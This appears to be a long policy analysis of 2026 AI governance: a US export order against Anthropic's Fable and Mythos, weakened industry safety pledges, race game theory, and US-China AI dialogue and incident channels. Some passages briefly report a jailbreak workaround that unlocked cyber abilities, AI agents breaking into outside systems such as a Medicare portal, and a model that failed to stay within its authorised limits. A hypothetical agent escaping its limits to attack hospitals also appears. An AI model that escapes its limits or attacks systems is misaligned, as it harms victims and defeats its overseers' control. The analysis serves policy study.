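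The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable and that Anthropic had refused.

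Anthropic replied that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known. It later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If those tests were sound, the Amazon report revealed nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. The same trick could still have unlocked something worse, which was the government's main fear, but the government has not published evidence that it did.

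### Why Americans lost access too

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the main demand of the 12 June letter, a licence requirement that covered every destination and foreigners inside the United States. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, so it could have kept some of the people best able to repair Fable's safeguards from working on them.

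Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the model. If Fable had 200 million users, half of them foreign, a check that correctly identified 99.9% of the foreigners would still let in 100,000 people whom the order excluded.

Checking people when they log in would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many people use a model through another company's software. An accounting firm in Ohio might use a program that automatically sends employees' questions to Fable. If a Canadian employee typed one, the firm could have exported the model without knowing it was using Fable.

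### Was using Fable an export?

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

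According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

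Both grounds have problems. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires before controlling an emerging technology. The regulation on military intelligence fits the worry about hacking quite well, but it applies only to particular countries, so it is hard to see how it justifies banning ordinary users in countries such as France.

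Using a model over the internet may also not count as an export. American law treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer, the law treats this as sending the code to China, because the engineer now has the technology. But someone who uses Fable gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code.

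For the same reason, BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, like rented computing, was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, had passed only the House when the letter went out.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how distillation might help the government's case. If a Chinese laboratory can rebuild Claude's skills from its answers, then access might amount to handing over the technology. But under the export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also requires a very large number of requests, so it would justify limiting bulk use better than banning everyone.

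Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify, but the order also covered answers that would not, such as recipes.

No court seems to have ruled publicly on whether the order was legal. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the government. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the court with little to cancel.

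### The exemption and the withdrawal

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100, all American. A French citizen working for one of them could therefore use Mythos, but a French government agency could not. Fable, the version with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

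On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

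Anthropic's own commitments are more specific. It promised to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat reports before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It had already trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

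None of these published terms keeps foreigners out. The government accepted better safeguards and more cooperation, which suggests that it could have asked for them without a nationality test. Sacks says the government did ask and Anthropic refused, so the order may have worked mainly as a threat. Anthropic had plenty to lose. It had filed for a stock market listing, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the listing.

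The order also affected other developers. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The administration had requested this under an executive order that was supposed to be voluntary.

Anthropic has proposed that the industry score jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they require and how easy they are to find. The first criterion favours Anthropic's side of the June argument, because Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could do what Fable had done. It is still sensible for a government to consider that criterion before removing a model from the market.

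### What the two measures kept from foreign users

Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers did not stop Chinese laboratories from using Claude through false accounts. It probably slowed them down and raised their costs, and it gave Anthropic a clear reason to close accounts. But MiniMax and Moonshot publish the weights of most of their models, so anyone can download whatever those models learned from Claude.

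If Anthropic's tests are right, the June order withheld nothing useful in the case that prompted it, because Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws and anyone in any country could run it privately. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability.

Keeping Mythos from a hostile intelligence service could deny it something that no open model offered, because the strongest American models were still far better at hacking than Kimi K3 in July. But Anthropic had already limited Mythos to about 200 organisations (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Semafor reports that American officials worried that some of those partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, had links to China. Removing that company from the list would have dealt with the worry with much less disruption.

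The case for restricting Fable depends on whether the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's abilities. If it did, a pause while Anthropic repaired the safeguards was reasonable, though it should have applied to Americans as well. Shutting both models down for everyone came closer to such a pause than the order as written. The shutdown also took a tool away from network defenders, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

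### How allied governments responded

The order made no exception for allies. On its face, it excluded even the staff of UK AISI, who had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected reactions from across Europe. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national defence. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it.

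IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was not aimed at Europe. On its account, the government was trying to deal with a safety problem and used export law because no other legal tool was immediately available, and Americans lost the models too. This is probably right about the motive, but the exemption two weeks later put American organisations first, which supports the allies' complaint about dependence.

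European politicians mostly called for more European AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had published a plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission hoped for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, but had not decided how to finance it.

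More data centres would not give Europe a model as good as Fable, and they would probably run on American chips. Chavez (2026) therefore argues in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that European ownership offers only limited protection, and that the United States should bind itself to rules. Before cutting off an ally, it would normally have to give notice, name its legal authority and allow time to fix the problem. It would also have to choose the narrowest restriction that worked. Under such rules, the Commerce Department might have given Anthropic a deadline to repair Fable.

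In June, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, but disclosed few details. A European Commission spokesman said any solution should not discriminate against partners, according to Grenada Chronicle. That will be difficult, because a list of trusted partners has to leave someone out. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, favoured only ten EU members. Partners might also lose their place on the list. When Lutnick approved the first organisations for Mythos, he reserved the right to change the list of them at any time.

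## Safety pledges that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic got its two models back in June partly by making promises to the US government. Most of the industry's safety promises are not made to a government, so a company can rewrite them when competition makes them hard to keep. Anthropic had already done this in February 2026, when it dropped a general pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe if the others carried on. American politicians make much the same argument about China.

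### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling" or delay the release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British policy, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the framework.

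The first version also stated in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

By May 2025 the exception was much wider. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Version 3.0 (2026) went further by separating what the company would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. It said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

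| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | May lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Must delay in only two situations | Usually no duty to delay |

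Both situations in version 3.0 concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, it will also delay its own model until its safeguards are as good as theirs.

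Suppose three companies are close to building such a model and one of them publishes nothing about its safety tests. Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are careful, so the policy doesn't require a delay. This is the most likely case. One secretive laboratory, in China or anywhere else, is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. It added a sentence saying so in April 2026, after readers found the wording unclear. The July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

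### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that its danger thresholds were vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial did not settle whether they would help someone make a weapon. Such results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had also shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth.

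Anthropic's other reason was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards on its own. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that nobody could yet secure a model's weights against the most capable state hackers. That is true, but under the original policy it would have been a reason to pause. It is a reason to drop the pledge only if pausing alone does more harm than good, which is disputed.

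Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected objections to the move away from "hard commitments" and replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise them. He is right, but this also means the old pledge gave rivals less assurance than many readers had thought. An online course, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, uses the change as an example of how a policy can become less rigorous while looking more polished.

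Version 3.0 did add some commitments that outsiders can check. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have independent experts review it publicly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document, so the state may not be able to enforce everything in Version 3.0.

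### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" dangerous capabilities before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before any adjustment, it promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

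A Chinese open-weight release could trigger this clause. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks, so OpenAI could consider relaxing its own limits on hacking if it judged Kimi K3 dangerous enough. OpenAI alone would make that judgement, and nobody outside the company could overrule it.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's version 2.2 are both based on the idea that one more unguarded model adds little risk when another is already available. This is often true of misuse, since a criminal who can download one model that writes malware gains little from a second of the same quality. But the idea is wrong for accidents, because each careless developer adds its own risk. If one developer has a 10% chance of a serious accident and a second independently takes the same risk, the chance of at least one accident rises to 19%.

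### When watching a rival is enough

How well a pledge holds depends on what a developer gains by breaking it. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer must each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard, such as several months of testing before each release. The scores below are invented and combine commercial success with safety.

| A developer's choice | Score if its rival keeps the safeguard | Score if its rival drops it |
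|---|---|---|
| Keep the safeguard | 4 | 1 |
| Drop it, when dropping it alone brings a large advantage | 5 | 2 |
| Drop it, when dropping it alone brings a small advantage | 3 | 2 |

When the advantage is large, each developer does better by dropping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival keeps the safeguard, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival drops it. Both developers therefore drop it and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

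Inspections showing that a rival is keeping its promise would not be enough to stop a developer from cheating, because the developer gains from cheating whether or not the rival cheats. To deter it, the penalty for dropping the safeguard must average more than 1 point per breach. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty for each one they catch must be more than 2 points.

Developers can punish cheating without a court. They release new models every few months, so one that catches its rival cheating can drop its own safeguard in the next round. The cheat gains 1 point once, then gets 2 points instead of 4 in every later round. On these numbers, keeping the pledge is the better choice if each round has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to another. But this only works if developers can detect breaches, and it fails if one of them believes that the next model will decide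 the contest permanently.

When the advantage is small, a developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival is 70% likely to keep the safeguard, keeping it is worth 3.1 points on average (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1), and dropping it is worth 2.7. At 30%, keeping it is worth 1.9 and dropping it 2.3, and the two choices are equal at 50%. Neither developer wants to cheat a rival it trusts, so a reliable way to check on each other can be enough without any penalty.

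### A model of the race

The best-known mathematical model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If the winner avoids disaster, a losing team still gets something, but less if the two teams are hostile.

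Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.3. If its rival considers losing as bad as a disaster, the rival will overtake whenever it can. The highest safety level the leader can then choose without being overtaken is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

Now suppose the rival values the leader's safe victory half as much as its own. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.6. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of the full prize. Letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of half the prize, which is slightly better.

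The first case matches Dario Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The second case shows how much that view depends on hostility. In this model, halving hostility lets the leader add as much safety as doubling its lead would.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams in their model take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This is a reason to worry about public benchmark tables, but not about inspections of safeguards, which the model leaves out. The model also assumes a single race with one winner. So far, American and Chinese developers have both kept releasing AI systems and finding customers, so the repeated version of the payoff example is more realistic.

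### Which payoffs fit the evidence

The payoffs appear to differ between safeguards. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, and says it did so on its own "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its 2023 policy, when no law required them to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's, New York's and the EU's laws. These examples do not look like a prisoner's dilemma, but the early frameworks took little effort to write, and companies may have hoped they would help keep stricter regulation away.

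By contrast, a developer that paused for a year would lose customers and researchers, and its rivals could use the time to overtake it. Anthropic evidently expected a lone pause to be very damaging. It weakened its pledge before any competitor had forced it to choose, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

The payoffs may also differ between countries, because a joint pause keeps the leader ahead. China might value a joint pause at only 2.5 points, while the United States values it at 4. If carrying on alone is worth 3 to either of them, the United States needs only to trust that China will stop too, but China would need a penalty for carrying on or some added benefit from stopping.

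### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, after agents had broken into outside systems, the two leading American developers stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on training aimed at releasing its latest models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

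OpenAI went further in late September. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

These pauses are evidence that competition does not rule out all restraint. But they were short or partial, and the companies had selfish reasons for them, since a developer whose agents attack other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. We can infer little from them about whether a company would stop for a year over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

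It is also unclear how much of their lead developers lost by pausing. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 64 days in November, less than the four-month average for open models in the first half of the year. The pauses may have helped Moonshot catch up, but the two figures come from different studies, and the first covers only one model.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Calls in 2026 for slower AI development included an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

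Amodei warned that without an agreed slowdown, AI agents working together might be able to seize control of the internet in as little as six months to a year, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He wrote that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation, but that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in "grave danger". In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and China's remote use of foreign data centres.

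The two halves of the essay are consistent if controls give the United States enough of a lead to slow down safely. They are harder to combine in a negotiation, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on a slower pace while asking Washington to keep China behind.

Anthropic's CEO called in an essay for curbs on China's AI development. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported the Foreign Ministry's reply on 14 September. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

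Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, had published his own warning a day earlier. The Korea Times reports that he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. He also warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system and critical infrastructure. Chinese officials evidently also fear that a reckless rival will develop advanced AI first.

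President Trump rejected a slowdown on the same day as Guo's reply. He called the push for one a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Later that month, CBS News reported, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The companies could still pause on their own, but the federal government would not impose the penalty that might keep all American developers at the same pace.

### Does "China will not stop" justify weaker American rules?

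The best case for putting the race first is about power. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. If the Chinese government gained a decisive military advantage from better models, careful testing in California would do little to reduce that danger. A rule that made American developers lose their whole lead could therefore make the world more dangerous, even if each American model became safer.

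Many people who stand to gain from light regulation have used this argument. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Their interests are a reason to ask which rules would actually make the US lose the race, though they don't make them wrong.

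Most of the proposed rules would reduce the American lead over China only slightly, since a safety plan, incident reports and a few weeks of testing take little time. Anthropic's closest competitors are also mostly American, so Congress could solve much of its collective-action problem without China by requiring the same safeguards of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge every frontier developer's safety case and for countries to harmonise their rules.

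Some safeguards also help the country that adopts them whatever its rivals do. Better containment of AI agents is one example, and protecting unreleased weights from theft is another. Protection from theft is worth more when the rival is reckless, so people who fear China most should want that rule most. In the payoff example, suppose keeping such a safeguard alone is worth 2.5 points instead of 1, and dropping it alone is worth 3. Keeping it is then better whether the rival keeps it too (4 points rather than 3) or drops it (2.5 rather than 2).

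The futility argument is stronger against filters on closed models, which lose much of their value once open models catch up, and against a year-long halt that China doesn't match. Both measures need either Chinese cooperation or a large enough lead, but that doesn't mean the United States should give up safeguards that work at home.

Assuming that cooperation will fail can also cause it to fail. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the US-China contest has held back an international framework for safe AI. If the advantage from cheating is small, a country that is sure its rival won't keep a safeguard will drop its own, and the rival will then have good reason to do the same.

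### Is China racing to general AI?

Much depends on whether China is trying to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The evidence from Chinese policy is mixed. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to developing general AI, although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI.

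Recent policy has put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set usage targets for AI devices and agents of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but no date for achieving general AI. This looks more like a plan to spread existing technology than a crash programme to build a superhuman system, though wider use also produces the money and data that such a programme would need.

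Several Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is general AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that general AI was only a step towards superintelligence. A shortage of chips slows them down, but the government has not told them to stop.

The evidence that Beijing is already in an all-out race is therefore weaker than American politicians often suggest. But published plans are an imperfect guide, because the government could have secret programmes or change course quickly. It would be more likely to change course if it believed that American companies were about to reach general AI first and that Washington meant to use it against China.

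## Talks between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

If each government fears that the other will soon pull ahead and misuse its lead, talking is one of the easier ways to find out whether the fear is justified. Since 2023, American and Chinese leaders have signed one international declaration on AI safety and announced a few smaller bilateral agreements. None of the published texts requires a developer to test, limit or withhold a model.

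| Commitment | What it requires | Could the other side see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Study the risks together; each country sets its own policies | Only if a government stopped taking part |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Nothing beyond attending | Not applicable |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Hardly, because command systems are secret |
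| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Another exchange of views in or by November | Yes, if the meeting didn't happen |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Set up a channel, with no published duty to use it | Often not, if a government kept an incident quiet |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026, as described by the US Treasury Secretary | Unclear, because his wording varied | Hardly, because military systems are secret |

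None of these commitments has a stated penalty either. A government that caught the other cheating could complain, cancel the next meeting or tighten its export controls, but it could do all of that without an agreement.

### From Bletchley to the nuclear statement

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed its declaration. They warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said the developers of these models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also accepted that national approaches might differ, so a government could comply by doing almost anything in good faith. The declaration's main value was that both the American and Chinese governments admitted in writing that the danger was real and international. But China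 didn't sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul, and the United States didn't sign the one in Paris in February 2025.

The first official talks between the two governments on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) link the failure to the make-up of the delegations and recommend sending senior officials together with technical experts. No second session followed under President Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years after Geneva without an official dialogue.

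In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, which describes conduct more clearly than anything they have agreed since. But it does not stop either country from using AI to interpret radar data, judge whether an attack is under way and recommend a response. A president with six minutes to react to a computer's warning would still make the decision, but might have little other information to base it on.

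### Two versions of the September 2026 agreement

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the two countries' trade talks, set up the dialogue. They held the first session during trade consultations between 20 and 23 September, according to China's Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

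The two governments published the results after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical apart from the names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". In both texts, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese government "in" November.

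The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text did not use the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could discuss the question and seek consensus, which sounds like a polite way of not agreeing. American documents use SI to mean AI, so the two texts still cover the same technology, but it isn't encouraging that the governments published different accounts of whether they had agreed on its name.

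Trump and Xi also seemed to want different things from the summit. Trump wrote beforehand that both he and China wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). At the White House, Xi called for the two countries to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

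In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help even if neither side trusted the other, since a good method for detecting whether a model can escape its test environment works equally well in both countries. Other methods are harder to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, for example, contains information that governments want to keep secret. By early December, neither government appeared to have published any results from a November session.

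MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should cover only shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks, misuse for weapons and unreliable systems. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. This would avoid the argument that dominated the Geneva talks, but it would also exclude open weights, the main way one country's weak safeguards cause problems for other countries.

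### How an incident channel could work

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. When that link opened in 1963, it carried typed messages rather than calls, partly to avoid misunderstandings. An AI channel would probably also need written messages, because the useful information would often be technical.

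Suppose an agent in training at a company in Hangzhou gets past its limits and starts breaking into the computers of American hospitals. American investigators see an attack from Chinese servers and could easily mistake it for a state operation. If the company finds the cause and tells the Chinese government, officials in Beijing can send their American counterparts the agent's internet addresses, the time it started and the steps taken to stop it. The Americans confirm receipt and warn the hospitals.

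Before a government can send a warning over a hotline, it has to learn of the problem, which depends on the company noticing it and on domestic reporting rules. OpenAI's security team took 54 days to record its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, and until then the government would have had nothing to send. China has a rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents, while the United States has no federal equivalent for AI developers. On paper, the Chinese government might therefore learn of an accident in China sooner than the US government would learn of one in the United States.

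The recipient also has to believe the message. A government that had attacked the hospitals deliberately could claim it was an accident. A claim of an accident would be more convincing if the government also sent something that helped the victims, such as a list of the passwords the agent had stolen, because a deliberate attacker would not want to give that up.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security in talks before the summit. The attack on the hospitals would probably meet that test. The Medicare breach might not have, since the agent apparently took no personal data. The channel would also do little about espionage like the GTG-1002 campaign, because a government is unlikely to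 report its own spies.

A short list of triggers for reporting would leave less room for argument than a general phrase like "national security threat". The list might include an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer losing the ability to shut a model down. Even with such a list, a government might stay silent to avoid embarrassment or to hide how capable its models had become. Keeping the reports confidential would reduce the risk of embarrassment but not the incentive to hide capabilities.

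### The record of US-China military hotlines

The two countries have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but they have often failed to use them in crises. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's top official for Asia, complained that on the few occasions Americans had used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

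One explanation is that Chinese officials can't say much until the party leadership has decided on a position, which takes time in a crisis. Another is that Beijing treats contact as something the other side has to earn. It suspended several military channels in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, and restored them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

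Routine notices have a somewhat better record. The Pentagon said China gave the United States some advance warning before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A planned test is easier to report than an accident, because officials have time to approve the wording. This suggests an AI channel would work best with an agreed form, a staffed office on each side and a deadline for acknowledging messages. Officials could practise by reporting minor incidents, so that they had used the channel before any disaster.

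It may help that Bessent and He, both civilians, lead the new dialogue, since Beijing has tended to cut military contacts first. But a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks. In September the two militaries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

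Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days earlier.

The official Chinese account quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account also says Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but that it describes no specific mechanism.

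According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC about the guardrails in an interview and acknowledged that the leaders had not defined them. Without a definition, the guardrails don't require either country to do anything, and the Chinese account doesn't mention them.

Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he also said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

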